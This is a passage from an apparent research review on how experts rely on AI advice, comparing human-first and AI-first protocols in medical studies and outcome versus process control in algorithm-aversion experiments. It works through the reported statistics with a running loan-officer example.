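If the officer switches to the AI's answer on a random share p of their disagreements, the team gets 750 + 100p decisions right, so deferring more often can raise the total from 750 to at most 850. Switching at random as often as he actually does would give about 800. He gets 837, so his ability to tell good advice from bad adds about 37 correct decisions. To do better than the AI, he needs some of this ability and must also defer about as often as that ability warrants.

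*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever her own chance of being right falls below some cut-off. As she raises the cut-off, accuracy first rises and then falls, peaking when the cut-off equals the AI's chance of being right. This seems sensible, though it assumes that she knows her own chance of being right in each case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a similar benchmark, comparing real people with a rational decision-maker who follows either the human or the AI, whichever has the higher expected score given the available information.

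The comparison of overrides also works under an AI-first protocol, where there is no first judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that, for two-option decisions, final accuracy equals the share of cases in which people follow correct advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. It follows that

team accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − mistaken overrides.

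In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, the AI was right on 75 per cent of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5 per cent. They overrode correct advice on 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 per cent. By the formula above, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, 11 points below the AI's. Overriding the same share of trials at random would have given about 60 per cent, so participants had some ability to spot the AI's errors, but not much.

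Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more. This seems to explain most of the accuracy gain in the same experiment. Between the first and last of its four conditions, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points. Following the AI that much more often at random would have raised it by 4.6 points, which leaves only 0.6 points for better judgement. A designer who looked only at accuracy might mistake what was mainly greater compliance for better judgement.

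### Four medical studies

Most of this research uses people with no professional stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis found lay participants or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 experiments. Campagner and colleagues are unusually relevant because they applied their measures to four studies with medical specialists and trainees. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions in total, but the samples they describe add up to 314 people. All four studies used a human-first protocol. The AI was a trained model in the X-ray study and a simulation in the others. None of the studies measured perceived control, because Campagner and colleagues chose observable behaviour over self-reports.

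They add several measures to the ones above. The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI from the first answer to the final one, corrected for agreement expected by chance. In the bank example, if half of the applications deserve approval, chance agreement is about 50 per cent. The officer's initial agreement of 72 per cent then becomes (72 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.44, his final agreement of 86.1 per cent becomes 0.72, and the index is 0.72 − 0.44 = 0.28.

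Self-anchoring bias is the ratio of how often experts who start out wrong reject correct advice to how often they accept it. A value of 1 means they do both equally often, and a high value means they stick to their mistakes. The officer scores 0.64. Automation bias is the corresponding ratio for experts who start out right and receive wrong advice, and the officer's score is 0.41.

| | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
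|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| Cases | 120 | 20 | 12 | up to 90 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Accuracy before advice | 79% | 56% | about 79% | about 80% |
| Accuracy after advice | about 80% | about 67% | about 88% | about 83% |
| Final agreement with AI | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Answers changed | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
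| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The accuracies marked "about" are estimates calculated from the published ratios, assuming that every answer was yes or no. That assumption is wrong for the endoscopy cases that asked for a severity score.

The MRI and X-ray columns make the best case against the agreement rate. Final agreement was almost identical, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed four times as many answers as the radiologists reading MRI scans. The radiologists mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice about seven times as often as they accepted it. They had nearly all of the influence on the final diagnosis, and the AI improved their accuracy by about one point. (The influence index for MRI is probably a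 little above zero, since every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues report has a positive one.)

The X-ray doctors seem to have achieved complementarity, but seven people judged 12 images each, making only 84 decisions, so this could easily be luck. In the ECG study, doctors improved a lot but still ended up slightly less accurate than the AI, like the loan officer. The endoscopy study supplied 12,000 of the decisions, so the pooled results mostly describe endoscopy.

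Less experienced doctors tended to defer to the AI more often. When shown only the AI's diagnosis, novices changed 25 per cent of their ECG answers and experts changed 6 per cent. Residents changed 31 per cent of their X-ray answers, compared with 18 per cent for sub-specialists. In endoscopy, trainees and specialists hardly differed.

Campagner and colleagues also conclude that explanations made self-anchoring worse in the MRI and ECG studies, but the ECG evidence for this looks weak. Doctors in that study saw the AI's diagnosis, revised their answers, and only then saw an explanation. The agreement figures suggest that the changes attributed to explanations are the ones made at this last step, when the doctors most willing to change had already done so. A cardiologist had also deliberately made 40 per cent of the explanations wrong or not entirely relevant.

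Some of the more complicated measures are hard to interpret. Appropriate influence is meant to measure how much better people rely on the AI than they would by chance, and it was negative in every study except the ECG one. But when a doctor and the AI are both right from the start, this counts as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence then rises, so a radiologist who is already certain and correct lowers the score. Campagner and colleagues also estimate that 19 MRI diagnoses with AI support are enough to prevent one error. If accuracy rose by only one percentage point, the number should be closer to 100. They calculate theirs from how much doctors' average accuracy varies, rather than by counting the errors avoided.

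They acknowledge that they did not correct for the large number of comparisons and that their results need confirmation. The contrast between MRI and X-ray probably still holds as a description of what these doctors did, but it is not good evidence about the two specialties in general, since the studies also differed in their cases, participants and AI systems.

### What the measures need, and what recording changes

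The switch rate, the weight of advice, r and s all require a recorded first judgement, so about 90 per cent of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step, human-first procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before the AI is involved. Researchers therefore know most about reliance under a protocol that many workplaces do not use.

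*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that one cannot infer reliance when an expert's first judgement matches the AI's advice. The formula for team accuracy assumes that experts keep their answer in such cases, which is only roughly true. In about 5 per cent of all cases in the X-ray study, doctors changed their answer even though the AI had agreed with it.

Not every change of mind is due to the AI. The endoscopy participants watched each clip twice, first without the AI's markings and then with them. Some of them would surely have noticed something new on a second viewing even without the markings. A researcher could measure how often this happens by showing another group the same clips twice without AI.

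Recording the first judgement may itself alter the final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues mention the risk that people anchor their second answer on their first. An officer who has typed "approve" may feel obliged to defend it, which would raise s and lower r. If so, his scores measure how he behaves when the bank makes him commit to an answer first. He might defer much more on an ordinary day, when the recommendation is already on the screen. To study an AI-first protocol, a researcher can give some officers the system and others only the files, then compare their decisions. The comparison shows how much the AI changes decisions on average, but not which decisions it changes.

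Accuracy, r and s also require a known right answer, which is especially hard to get in lending. If the bank refuses the baker, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Approving her may have been reasonable at the time even if she later defaults. A bank could calculate switch rates and weights of advice every week without waiting for repayments, if its officers record a first judgement. It would then know how often the system changes their minds, but not whether they are right to change them.

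## Who judges first, the expert or the AI

To measure the effect of order, researchers have to compare experts who see the AI's answer from the start with experts who see it only after committing to their own. Three studies have done this with professionals. The order made little difference to overall accuracy in any of them, but in two it seemed to change how closely experts followed the AI, in opposite directions.

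### One X-ray under both protocols

Suppose a radiologist reads the chest X-ray of a 58-year-old man with a cough and sees a small round shadow low on the right side. The AI system marks the spot and puts the chance of a nodule (a small growth in the lung) at 64 per cent. But the shadow is the man's nipple, which can look a lot like a nodule on an X-ray.

Under an AI-first protocol, the AI's mark is already on the image when the radiologist opens it. She looks at that spot first, asks herself whether it could be a nodule, and decides that it could. She notices how round the shadow is, gives less thought to where it sits, and reports a nodule, so the patient goes for a scan he did not need.

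Under a human-first protocol, the image opens without the mark. She works through the lungs, heart and bones in her usual order, takes the shadow for a nipple and records "no nodule". Then she clicks a button and the mark appears. She has to decide whether to reopen a question she has already settled. She looks again for a few seconds and keeps her answer, which is correct.

If the shadow were a real nodule and everything else stayed the same, the radiologist would catch it under the AI-first protocol. Under the human-first protocol, the radiologist would still record "no nodule", look again for a few seconds and miss it.

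Her mistake in the AI-first version is an example of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. In the human-first version, she may become attached to her own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, discuss several reasons people find it hard to reverse a judgement. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. People also dislike discarding work they have done, and they tend to look for evidence that they were right. In research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, reversing a decision was associated with more regret, even though it improved people's results.

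Anchoring on the AI should make experts accept more of its good corrections but also more of its mistakes, and attachment should make them accept fewer of both. Attachment is the bigger worry when the AI is usually right in a disagreement, as in the earlier bank example.

### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a likelihood for every finding and marked those at 60 per cent or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their answers first, then revealed the output and could revise. The AI was right on 94 per cent of findings, judged against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

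| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images where the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

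*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The overall accuracies are less impressive than they look. Only about 7 per cent of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93 per cent, higher than either group. The rows that separate the AI's right and wrong answers are more informative. They show that, as expected, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

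The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60 per cent threshold. The AI's confidence is nearly the same on either side, but the red triangle appears only above it. At the threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported a finding rose by about 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group. Since the human-first group hardly revised anything, most of its 11 points probably reflect real differences between the findings on either side. That leaves roughly 13 of the AI-first group's 24 points attributable to anchoring.

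This effect came mostly from non-critical findings. The AI-first group reported 76 per cent of the flagged non-critical findings, and the human-first group reported 65 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the most important diagnoses. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

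The human-first group held strongly to its first answers. It changed 70 of 10,560, and switched to the AI's answer in about 5 per cent of the cases where the two had disagreed. Its final answers were therefore almost the same as they would have been without the AI, so the experiment comes close to comparing radiologists with and without one. By that comparison, a fairly accurate AI improved accuracy by about one point.

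The AI-first group also seems to have taken disagreement with the AI more seriously. When its members reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent in the human-first group. These estimates are rough because some participants never asked for a second opinion.

Experts who judged before seeing the AI's advice took no longer, which surprised the researchers, though times varied so much that they could have missed a real difference. Judging first made the AI seem less helpful. On a seven-point scale for whether the AI had made them faster, the AI-first group averaged 4.2 and the human-first group 2.5. The gap in perceived usefulness was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and about 30 for the last five, so the human-first group did not come to see the AI as more useful with practice. Advice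 probably helps little once someone has finished their own analysis, because it mainly gives them another thing to check.

These findings are tentative because the study had only 19 participants. Fogliato and colleagues counted results as significant at the 10 per cent level instead of the usual 5, and the difference in perceived usefulness was not significant even at that level. They asked about usefulness, confidence, workload and willingness to use the tool, but not about perceived control.

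### Doctors working with a language model

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared having the doctor judge first with having the AI judge first. It involved 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. It listed its own diagnoses and commented on where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients.

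Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked each case out of 19, with points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The scores are therefore percentages of available marks, not percentages of patients diagnosed correctly.

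Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 85 per cent with the AI as a first opinion and 82 per cent with the AI as a second opinion. After adjustment for differences between cases and doctors, the gains over conventional resources were 9.9 and 6.8 points. The AI alone scored about 87 per cent in a sample of 30 answers, so doctors using it in either order did not outperform it.

The gains of 9.9 and 6.8 points come from different kinds of comparison, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the benefit of letting the AI go first. No third group worked without AI, so the baseline of 75 per cent comes from the human-first group's first answers. The 6.8-point gain therefore compares doctors with themselves a few minutes earlier, and some of it might have come from any second look at the case. The 9.9-point gain compares two different groups of doctors. When Everett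 and colleagues compared the two groups' final scores directly, the AI-first group was 3.0 points ahead, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 7.6 points ahead. This difference is not significant, but that does not show that the two orders are equally good.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This difference was significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The AI-first group was also faster, at 631 seconds per case against 688, but that difference became significant only after the researchers removed six participants who had not followed the instructions.

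These doctors revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. After the human-first group saw the AI's response, its marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The task may explain this, since a doctor can add a blood test to a list of next steps without retracting anything, while a radiologist who changes a finding has to admit that she misread the image. The AI also gave reasons, and doctors who volunteer for a study of AI diagnosis are likely to be open to its suggestions.

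The trial also showed the AI anchoring on the doctor's answers. The older experiment could not have shown this, because its AI's output did not depend on what the radiologist had written. Everett and colleagues had told the language model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Its list of diagnoses contained all three that the doctor had first proposed in 3 per cent of sampled cases when it had not seen those answers, and in 48 per cent when it had.

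A doctor in the human-first group could therefore have received what looked like a second opinion but was partly her own. She would have had more influence on the AI than she realised, and its agreement would have been poor evidence that she was right. The software could prevent this by getting the model's answer before passing on the doctor's. Instructing the model to ignore text it had already received was not enough here.

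Afterwards, at least 95 per cent of each group said they enjoyed the tool, found the collaboration valuable and would use it in their jobs. About as many said its recommendations had increased their confidence. Ratings this high leave little room for the order to make a difference, and none of the questions measured perceived control.

### When judging first brought experts closer to the AI

The most recent comparison suggests the opposite about agreement. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, built PULSE, a system that combines a medical language model with a search of the scientific literature. They tested it on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, and its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for junior specialists and 23 per cent for doctors in training who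 worked without it.

Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone and then again after reading the AI's output. Another three junior specialists and three trainees worked concurrently, with the output beside the case notes from the start. The serial group's final accuracy ranged from 48 to 56 per cent and the concurrent group's from 45 to 62 per cent. The best trainee beat the AI by only four cases out of 82, which could easily be luck.

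In the serial group, where doctors judged first, each doctor and the AI were either both right or both wrong on 85 to 94 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 88 per cent in the concurrent group. So doctors who judged first ended up closer to the AI, the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues found. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it 35 to 47 per cent of the time.

What people had to do in the second step may partly explain the difference. Doctors in the serial arrangement had to diagnose the whole case again, with the AI's output as the only new information. The veterinary radiologists could leave their 33 answers unchanged and move on to the next image. Doctors in the concurrent arrangement had to divide their attention between the AI's output and the patient's history, scans and laboratory results. If this is right, a hospital that wants doctors to consider the AI's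 advice should care at least as much about what they have to do after seeing it as about when they see it.

There are simpler explanations too. The groups were tiny and contained different people, half of the concurrent group were trainees, and Huang and colleagues do not report assigning anyone at random. A doctor and an AI can also be right on the same cases without always giving the same diagnosis, since they can be wrong in different ways on the rest.

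Huang and colleagues conclude that concurrent work preserves doctors' autonomy. They inferred this from how often the doctors' results differed from the AI's, and did not ask the doctors how much control they felt. By this measure, a doctor who barely read the AI's output would look as autonomous as one who read it carefully and disagreed.

### Making people think before they see advice

A human-first protocol is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think for themselves before they can use its advice. Besides making people commit to an answer first, a designer can make them wait while the advice loads or withhold it until they ask. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists advice on request among the three most common arrangements in studies of AI-assisted clinical decisions.

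Green and Chen (2019) had lay people record a prediction before seeing an AI's recommendation, which improved performance only marginally, according to Fogliato and colleagues. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) later tested cognitive forcing, also with lay people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, but forcing also reduced their trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it. Fogliato and colleagues report that making people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it has also improved performance, but took extra time. Designers who use cognitive forcing may therefore have to accept less satisfied users in exchange for better decisions.

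A later experiment suggests that committing to an answer is often not enough. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) recruited 108 people online, none with medical expertise in diabetes. From each of 20 pairs of meals, participants chose the one that would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice without an explanation and could revise their own. They then saw one of six additions and could revise again. Everyone judged before seeing the AI's choice, so the experiment compares the six additions but cannot show the effect of judging first.

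The AI was right in 1,674 of 2,160 trials, or 77.5 per cent. The following percentages are calculated by adding up the reported counts. Participants were right in 65 per cent of trials before seeing the AI's suggestions and 68 per cent afterwards. They switched to the AI's answer in 42 per cent of trials where only the AI was right, and gave up their own answer in 46 per cent of trials where only they were right. They were therefore slightly more likely to adopt the AI's mistakes than its corrections, and accuracy rose only because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

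Like the radiologists, these lay participants recorded an answer first, but they were far less attached to it. Experts who have spent years reading X-rays have good reason to trust their first impression, while people comparing photographs of meals may not. Results from lay people could therefore exaggerate how much experts will defer to an AI after judging a case themselves.

Of the six additions, showing percentages for the AI's confidence and for the participant's own chance of being right had the clearest benefit, improving accuracy significantly. Asking participants to estimate both confidence levels themselves made no detectable difference, nor did asking three questions about the meals or showing a chart comparing the participant's past performance with the AI's. One of the two kinds of explanation, written or visual, also helped, but the article is inconsistent about which. As a group,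 the additions that gave people useful information did better than those that mainly asked them to reflect more.

Participants also disliked some of the extra work. Those who had to estimate confidence levels rated the system 4.1 for ease and usefulness, compared with 5.4 from those who saw the better-liked explanation. The confidence-estimation group also reported less trust and comfort. One of them said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." Trust fell significantly in one other condition, either the questions or the chart (the text and tables are inconsistent here too). Average trust did not increase in any condition. Chen and colleagues measured satisfaction, trust and several related attitudes, but not perceived control.

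### Does judging first make experts feel more in control?

None of these studies measured whether judging first gives experts a stronger sense of control, though it seems natural that it would. Their questionnaires covered usefulness, confidence, trust, workload and enjoyment. The veterinary radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. They may have felt in control of their diagnoses and had no need of help, or the advice may just have come too late.

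Judging first plausibly strengthens decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision. A radiologist who has written "no nodule" before seeing the AI's advice knows she reached that answer herself. She can also tell afterwards whether the AI changed her mind, which is hard to know if she saw its answer from the start. When a questionnaire asks whether she would have decided much the same without the system, she can check her recorded judgment instead of guessing.

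But a human-first protocol also takes a choice away from the clinician, who may want to see the AI's output at once, perhaps because she has fifty images to read and would like to begin with the worrying ones. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* that clinicians may see judging first as a threat to their autonomy, citing a study of ophthalmologists by Bach and colleagues (2023). A clinician could easily feel both that the diagnosis was more her own and that she had less say over how she worked. If these two effects cancelled out, a single question about feeling in control might show no change.

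The evidence on actual influence is also inconclusive. When the veterinary radiologists judged first, they had nearly all of the influence on their final answers, whereas the doctors using PULSE ended up closer to the AI when they judged first. If experts' sense of control follows their actual influence, judging first could either strengthen or weaken it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to the two orders and ask separately how much control they felt over the decision and over the way they worked.

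### How patients see the order

Patients may care whether their doctor formed an opinion before consulting the AI. Schaffernak and colleagues ran two experiments in which members of the German public imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor gave an assessment before looking at the AI's output. The table shows average trust in the medical decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

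| | Doctor viewed images and AI output together | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Trust in a doctor who used no AI was 5.17. Compared with this, people trusted the decision less when an AI suggested a diagnosis from the start, but not when the doctor had judged first. The order made no difference when the AI only highlighted features. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness followed the same pattern. The order had less effect on whether people would follow the medical advice, perhaps because every consultation ended with worrying news that called for action.

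The participants' comments suggest why. In the first experiment, which did not vary the order, some people proposed without prompting that the doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and they thought the AI would be more useful as a separate second opinion. The results from Fogliato and colleagues give them some support, since radiologists who judged first did better when the AI was wrong. But patients who value two independent opinions would not get them from a system like the one in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI's list often followed the doctor's.

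The participants were about 25 years old on average, most were women, and many were employees studying part-time, so they were not typical eye patients. The consultations did not mention how accurate the AI was or whether it agreed with the doctor. The order may also be easy to miss. Of the 850 people who responded to the second experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 because they could not correctly say whether the doctor had assessed first, even after reading four consultations. Real patients would probably notice only if the doctor told them.

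The order may also affect whom people blame. Schaffernak and colleagues describe a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2026) in which lay people judged a fictitious malpractice case against a radiologist who had disagreed with correct AI advice. They were harsher when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the advice visible, than when the radiologist had read it first alone and then again with the advice. A doctor who judges first may therefore be blamed less if she overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong.

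## Letting experts adjust the AI's output

A protocol can also let experts change what the AI system produces. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) distinguish outcome control, which lets people appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, which gives them a say in how the tool is developed.

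In the bakery example, the loan officer has outcome control if he can lower the estimated risk from 11 to 7 per cent because he knows about the roadworks. He has process control if he helped to shape the system that produced the original estimate. For example, he and his colleagues might have decided that it should look at three years of takings instead of one, or chosen between two candidate models. They might also have set the balance between its errors, such as by accepting that the bank will turn away three customers who would have repaid for every defaulter it avoids. These choices affect every later applicant, but they don't help the baker if nobody considered roadworks when making them.

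Most research has been on outcome control. It began as a search for ways to reduce algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. The studies therefore mainly measure whether people use the algorithm or follow its advice, and any conclusions about perceived control are usually inferred from that behavior.

### Forecasting students' test scores

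The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants read nine facts about a real high-school student and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised mathematics test. A statistical model predicted the percentile from the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants knew this and earned a bonus for accuracy.

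In the first two experiments, most participants had to decide before they began whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all 20 students. The researchers varied what participants could change if they chose the model. The first experiment had 288 lay participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 lay participants who were online workers.

| Experiment | What participants could change | Share who chose the model |
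|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 1 | Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The model was much more popular when people could adjust its forecasts, but reducing the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not a lot. They did not test limits below 2 or above 10, where allowing larger adjustments might have made the model more popular.

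They also did not ask participants how much control they felt. Participants' choices are weak evidence of this, because anyone who likes the fixed model can choose the adjustable one and leave its forecasts alone. A sensible person might therefore prefer the adjustable model without caring about control. But this doesn't explain the 2-percentile result very well, because even someone who adjusted every forecast in the right direction could only have reduced an average error of 17.5 to about 15.5. That prospect alone seems unlikely to have persuaded another 21 per cent of participants to use the model, so a wish for control probably contributed.

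People who chose the model used, on average, between half and two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. They moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, by 2.6 when it was 5 and by 1.3 when it was 2. They may have taken the limit as a guide to how large a reasonable adjustment would be. If loan officers do the same, whoever sets the slider's limits has a good deal of influence over the officers' final figures.

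The third experiment measured participants' satisfaction with their forecasting method on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned 818 online workers to one of three methods for a first round of ten forecasts. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one. Confidence in the method differed little between the groups.

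Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. About half the people in each adjusting group kept their method. Of the people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30 per cent now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had had to use it unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues think that adjusting the model raised people's opinion of it relative to themselves. But the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how poorly they forecast.

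People want to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent. When the forecasts came from another participant, the share who chose them rose by almost as much, from 21 to 41 per cent. People may dislike committing to anyone else's judgement without a chance to correct it.

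### Using a model more and using it worse

In the first two experiments, participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors than those who could not, even though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. They did better because more of them used the model at all. If u is the share of people who use the model, M is the average error of their forecasts, and P is the average error of people who rely on themselves, then

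average error = u × M + (1 − u) × P.

In the second round of the third experiment, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged and 24.5 for people who relied on themselves. Suppose that these errors also apply to the second experiment, where 47 per cent chose the fixed model. The average error is then 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. If adjustment raises uptake to 71 per cent and does no harm, the average falls to about 20.0. In general, adjustment pays as long as the error it adds to the model's forecasts is less than

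(u₁ − u₀) ÷ u₁ × (P − M),

where u₀ and u₁ are the shares who use the model without and with adjustment. With these figures, the most that adjustments can add before the benefit disappears is about 2.1 percentiles. This is only a rough calculation, since it mixes two experiments and the people in the third had picked their own methods.

Those who adjusted by up to 10 percentiles in that round had an average error of 17.9, no worse than the unchanged model. Those who adjusted freely had an average error of 20.25, about 2 percentiles worse than the unchanged model, which would wipe out nearly all of the gain. The difference does not seem to be due only to who picked which method, because people offered limited adjustment also did better, as a group, than people offered free adjustment.

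According to the formula, adjustment has no such benefit when everyone has to use the model anyway, since uptake cannot rise, or when people would get equally good answers elsewhere. In both cases, there is no gain from uptake to offset any harm the adjustments cause.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people recruited online, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was off by about 80. Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, 51 per cent chose to use it, compared with 74 per cent of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group did not choose whether to use the model, because they saw every prediction and could change it by any amount.

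The average error was 128 bicycles for the group offered a fixed model, 110 for the group offered limited adjustment and 100 for the group that could adjust freely, though the last two did not differ significantly. Offering adjustment therefore reduced the average error by up to 28 bicycles, but the error would have been lower still, around 80, if everyone had submitted the model's predictions unchanged. The bank in the bakery example already scores every application, so a comparison with the unchanged model is more relevant to it than a comparison with people who may refuse to look at the score.

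Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of these had access to its predictions. Some surely found real mistakes, but others will have been lucky, since each participant made only 20 predictions.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether seeing how the model works could replace the ability to adjust it. Some participants saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions, and 64 per cent of them chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw no charts. The difference was not significant, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. They suggest that a tangible sense of control matters more than transparency, but they inferred that sense of control from people's choices rather than measuring it.

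### More uptake, lower accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, designed their experiment so that adjustment could not help in the way it had before. They gave 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, the same kind of test-score forecasts and the same statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. The students chose between a recommendation from the model and one from another person, rather than between the model and their own forecasts. The researchers selected human recommendations that were almost identical to the model's for each profile and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

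The students chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they could not change the recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Students who could adjust the recommendation were also more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Both sources gave nearly the same advice, so choosing the algorithm more often could not make up for the lost accuracy.

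Sele and Chugunova were most concerned about which recommendations the students changed. The students were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far off than when it was nearly right, and when they did change a bad one, they tended to change it by less. A bank wants the opposite from a human check, but the result isn't very surprising, because the students had only a short profile to go on and no independent way to tell which recommendations were wrong.

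The study measured confidence, not perceived control. If confidence is a sign of feeling in control, then experts' sense of control and their accuracy moved in opposite directions in this study.

### Control over how the model is built

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (not the similarly titled article by Dietvorst and colleagues), compared process control with outcome control, using participants from two online platforms. People were less averse to the algorithm if they could choose which learning algorithm would train the model. Letting them change the input factors did not reduce aversion. Having both process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than having only one.

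This suggests that a bank could offer its officers either kind of control and get much the same uptake. Process control may be the safer choice, since an officer who has picked a model cannot afterwards make its answer worse for a particular customer. But Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the earlier finding on outcome control and describe reproducibility as a challenge, although Bohlen and colleagues later replicated it clearly. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of process and outcome control with professionals.

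It is also unclear why choosing an algorithm should matter more than choosing its inputs. A loan officer knows a lot about which facts predict default and probably very little about learning algorithms, so one would expect him to care more about choosing the inputs. If people like choosing the algorithm even though they can't judge it, they may be responding to the act of choosing rather than to any real influence on the predictions.

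Some forecasting research is more encouraging about how people use this kind of control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites studies in which forecasters who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. People are often good at avoiding the worst models, even if they do not always find the best one. A bank might therefore let its officers reject the weakest of several candidate models. The officers might then feel less need to move the slider.

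### Following advice because one may change it

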